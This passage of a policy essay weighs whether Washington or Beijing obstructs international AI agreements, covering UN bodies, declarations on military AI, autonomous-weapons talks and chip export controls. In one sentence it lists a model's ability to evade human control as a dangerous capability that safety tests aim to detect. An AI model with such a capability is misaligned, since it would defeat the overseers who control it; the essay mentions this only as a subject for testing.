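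The objection about censorship is stronger. In the same debate, Russia's delegate said that discussions in the new UN bodies should rest on respect for state sovereignty and "compliance with national laws by AI developers". In a country that censors political speech, a developer that complies with the law has to censor its model. If a UN text endorsed that principle, American companies would find it harder to refuse demands to censor their models. Many developing countries also emphasised sovereignty when they spoke about the Dialogue, though most were probably thinking of their dependence on foreign technology.

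American officials also worry that Beijing will shape whatever the UN produces. CSIS gives this worry some support, saying that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI, and that China has invested heavily in international standards bodies, though with mixed results. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, and the Group of 77, which negotiates for most of them, makes joint statements with China.

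Before the Geneva session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI infrastructure and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. China's delegate had already urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A forum that follows most governments' priorities will therefore spend much of its time on Beijing's preferred subject.

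This should also concern advocates of coordination, because the delegates might still have said little about limits on frontier AI if the United States had supported the Dialogue from the start.

### What Washington loses by staying out

Advocates reply that American absence increases Chinese influence. The US AI Action Plan told diplomats to counter that influence in international bodies, but CSIS points out that Kratsios's approach was to minimise the role of those bodies. CSIS expects China to fill the leadership gap. Axios warned that, if AI disasters happen, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on dealing with them. The February vote gives the argument some weight. An American government that wanted a more independent or more security-focused panel could have found allies among the European and Asian democracies, but only Paraguay sided with the United States.

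The administration would answer that it is building influence by other means. Its Pax Silica initiative, a non-binding arrangement to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Another 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Kratsios wants countries to run American technology within their own borders. A government that depends on American chips and models may care more about Washington's opinion than about a UN report.

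That strategy depends on Washington being a reliable supplier. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government delayed the release of one, Fable 5. Some companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Governments can also join both camps, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica in June and sent a deputy prime minister to sign the WAICO agreement in July.

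The advocates have the better argument about influence. Participants in the closed discussion agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to make progress with American engagement, and the US gained nothing obvious by losing the vote 117 to 2. But more influence over the UN would not amount to an agreement on frontier AI. The same participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download. If Washington joined every UN body, those bodies would matter more, but they would still have no proposal before them to limit what American or Chinese laboratories build.

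### Why Washington endorsed the New Delhi declaration

In February 2026, the same month as the vote on the panel, the United States and China both endorsed an international declaration on AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting. The first count of endorsements was 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Britain, which, like the United States, had refused to sign in Paris.

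The endorsement is surprising because Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had restated the policy more bluntly than before in his summit speech. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told the other delegations that looking after their own people did not mean joining efforts that were "purely symbolic," as the New Delhi declaration largely was, or that sacrificed national self-determination.

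Kratsios did not mention the declaration, so the reasons for accepting it have to be inferred from its contents and the circumstances. The table compares the declaration with the Paris text.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theme in the title | "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI | "AI Impact" |
| United Nations | Reaffirmed the commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention |
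| Environment | Sustainability as a priority, with an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient AI |
| Safety | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", with praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, with "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| US response | Refused | Endorsed |

The Indian hosts left out most of the language that had reportedly annoyed the Americans in Paris. The text does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "governance", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories promise cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", but mostly just "take note" of the summit's charters and platforms. The text also encourages countries to widely adopt AI, which American companies want to sell them.

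Washington also had a diplomatic reason to accept the host's declaration. Kratsios had come to New Delhi to promote American AI exports, and rejecting the declaration would have been at odds with that goal. He reminded his audience that Trump had repealed an export rule that put India in "a supposed second tier", and he announced new financing for countries that buy American systems.

The New Delhi endorsement shows that the US will support some multilateral texts, even one that China supports. Washington objects to the UN having a role and to language about equity, climate and catastrophic risk. This makes the leaks from Paris more believable, since different wording seems to have been enough to change the American answer.

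The endorsement is little evidence that Washington would accept restraint, though, because the declaration sets no limits. Under the invented figures used earlier for signing a vague text, the endorsement would raise the estimated probability that Washington is ready for real limits from 0.11 to about 0.12. China's endorsement of the same text deserves equally little credit.

### The Manchester Compact

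Britain may soon make a harder request of both governments. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. It will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

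Both governments could probably accept the parts about human oversight and beneficial use without changing what they do. Ma told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control, and few governments would object to beneficial use. Disclosing incidents and allowing independent checks would be harder, depending on what Britain means by them. A government could accept checks that companies arrange for themselves much more easily than checks by outsiders who can publish their findings.

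The compact would help distinguish American objections to the UN from objections to restraint. The G20 is not a UN body, and a close US ally will draft the text. If Britain also avoids the Paris declaration's vocabulary and Washington still refuses independent checks, the most likely explanation will be that Washington does not want the checks themselves. The June 2026 order suggests that it might accept a voluntary version, since American developers can already choose to give the government early access to their models.

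China would have to decide whether to let people from other countries examine its most advanced models. WAICO doesn't require such checks, and Beijing could object that they infringe its sovereignty. Accepting them would be far better evidence of its intentions than anything it has signed at the UN or in Shanghai.

British officials would learn more by putting independent checks into the first draft and recording which delegations ask to remove them than by making every item voluntary, as India did. They will be tempted to make everything voluntary because a summit with two famous signatures looks like a success.

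## Declarations on military AI

Most of the texts China has endorsed do not apply to armed forces. The Paris declaration circulated with a footnote restricting it to civil uses, and the UN's Global Dialogue leaves out military AI. China has been much less willing to sign texts that cover military uses. In Seoul in 2024 it declined a non-binding document that the United States accepted, and in 2026 both governments declined the next one. These cases do not fit well with the claim that Washington is the main obstacle to agreement.

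### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* reported that the participating governments agreed a 25-point "call to action". They promised to give the responsible use of military AI a higher political priority, and to develop and use the technology in line with their existing legal obligations.

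The United States and China both signed the statement issued at the REAIM summit. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 signatory states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. News reports gave totals of 60 or more. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, described the text as "modest" and reported critics' complaints that it ignored AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill without human intervention, and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. According to TechSpot, Israel was the only attending government that did not sign, so signing did very little to distinguish one country from another.

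Washington also used the summit to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, invited "all states to join us". Governments that endorse the voluntary declaration say they will test military AI systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. At The Hague, China had recommended working through the UN instead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

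China's absence from the American declaration is weak evidence that Beijing is obstructing agreement. Great powers seldom endorse norms written by a rival, and nobody expected Washington to join the Chinese-led WAICO. The REAIM texts allow a fairer comparison because neither country wrote them or hosted the summits.

### Seoul, 2024

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Participants came from 96 countries, and 61 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The United States endorsed it and China did not, as Joyce Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it, and the hosts again left Russia out.

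The blueprint was not legally binding, but it went further than the Hague text. It covered compliance with international law, human oversight and risk assessment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). It also included a promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" that bear on the use of nuclear weapons, GZERO Media (2024) reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first summit had been about shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action" (DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*).

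Seoul was therefore nearly the reverse of Paris five months later, with Beijing declining to sign and Washington signing. Anyone who counts the Paris refusal against Washington should count this one against Beijing. Under the invented figures used earlier for a vague declaration, declining lowers the estimated chance that a government is ready for restraint from 0.30 to about 0.18. China's signature in Paris would then raise that estimate by less than one percentage point. The drop is smaller if Beijing objected to a particular clause or to the forum, just as Washington's was smaller after accounting for its dislike of the Paris wording.

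Seoul is also one of the few cases that show how China responds when the United States has already agreed. The United States and about sixty other governments had accepted the text, but China did not, although advocates hope that China would join if the United States were willing. Joe Biden was president, so China cannot have been reacting to Donald Trump's policy, though it could have been reacting to American chip controls.

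### Why China declined

China gave little public explanation for not endorsing the blueprint. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said after the summit that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles there. She referred reporters to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023, and said China would stay open and constructive. She did not say what was wrong with the blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says China opted out "likely for strategic reasons" but does not specify them.

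Beijing may have objected to the forum. It had asked for military AI to be handled through the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. But China had signed the Hague text eighteen months earlier at a summit in the same series, so the forum can't be the whole reason. Russia's exclusion can't be the whole reason either, because Russia was also missing from The Hague.

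The main change was that the blueprint was more specific. By then, armed forces were also deploying the kinds of systems it covered, such as AI-enabled drones. A government that expects to rely on such weapons in a war over Taiwan might sign a general appeal for responsibility but avoid anything that other countries could later quote against a particular programme. This reading is the least flattering to Beijing, and it fits the sequence of signatures better than the other two.

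The nuclear clause may also have mattered. Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted the Lima pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul wording also covered actions that inform such a decision. China may have accepted only the narrower wording to keep some freedom to automate its nuclear forces. Or Xi may have preferred to make the promise beside an American president, where it counted as a concession to Washington, rather than as one of sixty countries on a list. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

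### Paris and A Coruña

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a main declaration, which Washington and London refused to sign, and a second one on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. The second had the backing of 26 countries, fewer than half as many as supported the main text. Neither the United States nor China appears to have backed it. Those who cite Paris as evidence that Washington is the main obstacle rarely mention the second declaration.

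REAIM's third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a commitment to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China and the United States both opted out, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More governments joined afterwards, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, but not China or the United States.

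| Text | What governments promised | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | To use military AI responsibly and lawfully | 57 or more | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | To follow voluntary norms on testing, training and control | More than 50 by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Human oversight, risk assessment, human control over nuclear use | 61 | Endorsed | Declined |
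| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | To follow 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons | 45 | Declined | Declined |

RSIS (2026) noted that this was the first REAIM document without the support of either China or the United States, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This tension may explain part of the fall in endorsements since Seoul, but it does not explain China's position well, since that had not changed.

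Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries, Dawn reported. He added that the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it urgent both to build military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The dilemma is worse for weapons than for civil AI, because a general who holds back a drone that could win a battle is immediately at a disadvantage if the enemy does not hold back. The REAIM texts also have no means of verification, so a government that keeps its commitments can't know whether others do.

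Later in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the civil declaration in New Delhi, which encouraged adoption of AI. Both had refused the military declaration earlier that month, so the two governments took the same position on each text.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Unlike the REAIM summits, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons aimed at a treaty. This 1980 agreement lets its members add protocols restricting particular weapons. For more than a decade, members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons.

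On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Magnus Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's newsletter, campaigns for a treaty. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chairs the CCW committee, had proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to finish in 2027.

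According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had both made clear that they preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference in Geneva.

The members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three the phrase was gone, and governments had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

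The change of verb matters because "negotiate" would have committed the members to bargaining over a text, while governments can "elaborate" an instrument that contains only voluntary guidelines. The decision of 21 November gives them two years and leaves open whether the result will be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

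This is the first of the military cases in which Washington looks clearly more obstructive than Beijing. China did not vote against the October resolution. ABC News, The Express Tribune and Løvold all name the United States and Russia, but not China, as opponents of stronger language. As a member of the convention, China could have blocked the final decision but did not.

China's position is narrower than this suggests. In 2018 it told the convention's members that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it listed the features of weapons it considered unacceptable, including a lack of human control throughout a mission, no way to stop the weapon once it had started, and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. If the ban covers only systems with all those features, adding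 an off switch would exempt a weapon, and China would give up almost nothing.

Beijing also had little need to object in November. Russia and the United States were already removing the language that might have restricted Chinese weapons, so China could stay quiet and avoid the blame. Its silence could reflect either real support for rules or relief that others were removing that language. China's response to a draft that Washington and Moscow both accepted would show which explanation is right.

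Even here the United States was probably not the decisive obstacle. If the American delegation had dropped its objections on the last night, Russia would still have refused to "negotiate", and under the consensus rule its refusal alone would have blocked agreement. American support would matter more if the hundred or so countries that want binding rules moved to a new forum, as some observers and former officials suggest they should be ready to do. Russia could not veto a treaty there, but a treaty without the United States, China or Russia would leave out the armed forces most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

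### What changes with the American president

Washington's position on military AI depends heavily on who is president. Under Biden, the United States endorsed the texts in The Hague and Seoul and promoted its own declaration. It also voted in 2023 for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. Under Trump, it declined to endorse the text in A Coruña and voted against the resolution of October 2026. Judging by the two governments' refusals, Beijing would have seemed more reluctant in late 2024, but Washington probably would have two years later.

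Biden's officials also rejected calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 they proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which is roughly what Trump's diplomats wanted five years later. The change of president affected American votes on declarations much more than the American view of legal limits. The next administration may well return to the voting pattern of 2023 and 2024, but advocates would still be far from securing American agreement to legal limits.

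China's record has been steadier. It signed the vaguest REAIM text and declined the two that followed, all under the same leader, while the American presidency changed hands. Beijing has been more willing to make commitments to Washington alone, as in the Lima pledge and the understanding about humans in military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in 2026. Neither side can check whether the other follows the principles in those commitments.

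The military cases provide little direct evidence about frontier AI, since none of these texts would have restricted what a laboratory trains. They are still relevant because civilian and military users rely on the same chips and models. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre, or asked what they were computing, might learn something about the People's Liberation Army. Verified limits on AI development would therefore require Beijing to accept outside scrutiny in an area where it has been unwilling to endorse voluntary principles. American officials would face the same problem with the Pentagon's data centres.

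## Chip export controls as the price of a deal

China's armed forces and its AI laboratories want the same advanced chips, and Washington has restricted the supply to both since October 2022. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls are what Beijing has "most consistently wanted reopened". Looser controls are therefore the obvious thing for Washington to offer in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI safety. In 2026 Washington kept chip controls out of its AI talks with Beijing, and people who favour those talks disagree about whether that was right.

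### What the controls cover

A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips or chip-making equipment to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which by default refuses licences for the most advanced chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's processors. The aim is to limit Chinese companies' computing power for developing and running frontier AI, whether civilian or military, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

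This gives Washington leverage because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and China, as McGuire's estimate of its output showed, cannot yet make nearly enough of its own. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, which a researcher can email, because chips have to be physically shipped and officials can count and stop them. The leverage will shrink as Chinese factories improve, and each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to improve them.

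### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump said he had told Xi, who responded favourably (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for the change.

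The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January. It would judge each application on its merits if the seller met the conditions in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The sales must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments to China also can't exceed half the volume the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS eases rules on exports of chips to China* (2026).

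The testing rule also gave the government a way to collect its fee. The chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and on 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on them (Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026)). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the fee became an import duty.

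None of the published conditions concerns the safety of AI models. A Chinese laboratory could buy H200s without testing its models for dangerous capabilities or reporting an accident, and Beijing made no public commitment on AI in return. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Washington asked for money and commercial advantage in exchange for a real concession on chips.

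Beijing then held back most of the chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. Ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. But by early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Chan's statement that Beijing turned the H200 down is therefore a little too strong, but it is right about the direction of Chinese policy.

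### AI talks that left out chips

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Greer said afterwards that controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment had been excluded. Five days later he called the best chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said that conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations" (The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026)).

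The agenda did include rare earths, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). China dominates the supply of these metals and had suspended its own export controls on them in October 2025. So the two governments were discussing rare earths, which China can withhold, but not the chips that the United States was already withholding. Chinese officials could reasonably find that one-sided. An American official would answer that rare earths belong in a trade negotiation and chips are a national security matter, though Trump had put a price on the H200 chip nine months earlier.

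### The curbs on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could often rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, for instance. A rule the bureau released on 15 November is meant to close this route. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

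The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800 on Nvidia's published specifications, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though many American-owned operations there are exempt.

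The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump addressed the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen and was due to meet Xi. The official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side in the AI talks, so poor communication between departments can't explain the clash with the summit.

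It may have been a deliberate show of pressure, or a response to domestic politics. Huang's resignation from Nvidia amid an espionage scandal had emboldened China hawks in Congress, who were pushing for stricter controls (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

### Does Washington ask for restraint and offer nothing?

Some advocates complain that Washington wants restraint from China, offers nothing in return and keeps tightening the pressure. Washington was tightening the pressure in the autumn of 2026, but the complaint overstates what it asked for. In September it asked Beijing for a warning system, not for any limit on Chinese laboratories, and the administration had itself "flatly rejected" calls to slow AI development, as Curi and Caputo put it. Washington offered nothing in the AI talks, but it did make a substantial offer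 on the H200 chip, which it never connected to safety.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao observes that Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls against the Chinese companies that build frontier AI. Xiao also criticises Beijing, which asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them. As a result, the Americans have proposed much of the agenda.

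Xiao asks governments only to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue" and to tone down the language of rivalry, and does not make the repeal of existing controls a condition for talks. Washington would have given up very little by doing this in November. The remote-access rule already gave existing data centres 90 days to comply, so publishing it a week after the summit would hardly have changed how much computing power Chinese companies could rent. Delaying the rule without announcing it would not have warned Chinese companies, which hawks could fairly say would have used any warning to rush in orders.

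It is harder to show that the pressure has prevented an agreement. In September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident line with every chip control still in force. Triolo's claim that the controls have "blocked" an international safety regime may yet prove right about agreements more ambitious than these.

### Is Beijing using safety talks to get chips?

Hawks suspect that China's interest in AI safety is mostly a way to get American technology. They have good evidence from the 2024 Geneva talks, where several participants say the Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls. If chips were still China's main reason for talking in 2026, it should have stayed away once Washington took them off the agenda, or at least refused to continue without relief from the controls.

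China did neither, as far as the public record shows. Its officials took part in the September talks, called them "not bad" and agreed to meet again about AI. They did not immediately accept the American proposal, but they did not publicly ask for chips in exchange for accepting it. A week before the meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry had dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". A government that hoped to trade safety concessions for chips would more likely have emphasized its worries about AI.

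The remote-access rule gave Beijing a second opportunity to link chip controls to the AI dialogue. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned the dialogue. Beijing has made this kind of link before, when it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

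The stockpile in Hong Kong is also hard to reconcile with the hawks' account. If Beijing had joined safety talks to get chips, it would probably have taken the ones it had already been offered. The hawks could reply that Beijing really wants chip-making equipment, or better chips than the H200. This is plausible for a country trying to supply itself, and Greer's exclusion also covered equipment.

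Still, China's attendance is only weak evidence against the hawks' explanation. AI was one item in a wider economic negotiation, and walking out would have put a tariff truce and a presidential summit at risk. To use invented figures, if a China interested only in chips would have attended 60 percent of the time, and a China that also wanted a safety channel 90 percent of the time, someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of the hawks' explanation to 40 percent. Washington also asked for little. If it ever asks Beijing to limit its laboratories, Chinese negotiators may well demand chips in exchange. That would not prove that their interest in safety was false, since governments usually want something in return for a major concession.

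### Sheehan's case for talking without trading

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to talk about AI safety and leave chips out of those talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers of its own AI for its own reasons. The two countries would exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities in a model, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some methods would also help the other side build better models, and Sheehan would accept a little of that. Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

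On this view, a bargain over chips would spoil the exchange. Making advanced AI safe is an unsolved technical problem that keeps changing, so it takes people who really want to solve it. A government that promised more safety work only to get chips would do that work half-heartedly. Sheehan says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips.

The argument is persuasive for shared safety practice, because an agency can run every test it promised but choose easy ones, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The argument is weaker for verified limits on development, because an inspector counting the chips in a data centre gets the same number whether the owner is sincere or resentful. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to missile limits because each could watch the other and each got something in return. Neither had to care about the other's safety. Sheehan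 considers binding agreements unlikely for now, so this objection does not apply to the proposal itself, but it does make "never trade chips for safety" too broad a rule for a treaty.

The September talks were consistent with Sheehan's advice on chips and produced a channel, but there is no public sign yet of the technical exchange the advice was meant to protect.

### How the same controls can block a deal or enforce one

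Export controls can discourage an agreement because they reinforce Beijing's fear that any proposed limit is another way of holding China back. The same controls could help enforce an agreement, because they are one of the few penalties Washington could impose on China quickly and without force. Which effect is stronger depends on whether Beijing can change the controls by changing its behaviour.

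Suppose Beijing values access to American chips at 4 and would lose 3 by keeping to limits on its laboratories. These numbers are invented and exclude anything Beijing would gain from equivalent American limits.

| American policy | Beijing accepts and keeps limits | Beijing refuses limits | Beijing's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay whatever Beijing does | −3 | 0 | Refuse |
| Sales go ahead whatever Beijing does | 1 | 4 | Refuse |
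| Sales go ahead only while Beijing keeps the limits | 1 | 0 | Accept |

Greer's position on the "crown jewels" resembles the first row, and the H200 licences, which had no safety conditions, resemble the second. Only the conditional policy in the third row gives Beijing a reason to accept limits. It is close to Salib's recommendation that Washington keep trade restrictions in reserve.

Beijing would also have to believe the promise. If *q* is the chance that Washington keeps allowing chip exports, accepting limits is worth 4*q* − 3 to Beijing, which is positive only when *q* is above 75 percent. American policy has changed direction so often that a Chinese official might reasonably estimate a lower chance. And if China's own factories reduced the value of American chips from 4 to 2.5, even a promise sure to be kept would not be enough. Advocates who want to use chips as a bargaining tool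 and hawks who want to use them as a threat therefore both have reason to hurry.

The controls could also make it easier to check compliance with a treaty. The November rule gives sellers and data-centre operators reason to find out which customers have Chinese owners and how much computing power each customer uses, and treaty inspectors would need similar records. But Washington currently collects this information to restrict one country, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as neutral monitoring.

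### How consistent Washington has been

Since 2022 the controls have mostly become stricter, but not steadily.

| Date | American decision | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's officials issue the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | Tighter, on paper |
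| May 2025 | Trump's officials say they will not enforce it | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales | Looser |
| September 2026 | Washington excludes chips from the AI talks | None |
| November 2026 | New rule restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

Washington approved H200 sales to ten of China's largest technology companies, which it would not have done if its first priority were to deny China computing power. Kapoor (2025), in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*, called the decision a notable shift, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that American policy only ever hardens. The decision could be defended as a plan to sell China the second-best chips, keep the best and discourage Chinese companies from switching to domestic suppliers, but the November rule weakens that defence because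 it also covers rented H200s. The simpler explanation is that several groups in Washington want different things from the controls, and Trump has sided with different groups at different times.

The sale also weakens the common objection to bargaining that the H200 was too important to national security to exchange for a safety commitment, since the same reasoning would rule out exchanging it for 25 percent of the price. A hawk can consistently answer that the sale was a mistake Washington shouldn't repeat, but that doesn't defend what the administration did.

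This history gives advocates some hope of changing Washington's mind, because a president who sold chips for revenue might trade them for something else, but it also gives Beijing less reason to rely on any resulting deal. Beijing left most of the H200s in Hong Kong, so the chip that Washington has been willing to sell may not win many concessions. Access to chip-making equipment would probably win more, but Washington could offer it only once because it would help China escape the controls for good.

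## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their AI talks did not cover chips, but the two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. These talks are the most direct test yet of the claim that Washington is the main obstacle, because this time Beijing had to respond to requests from the Trump administration.

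### The Beijing summit in May

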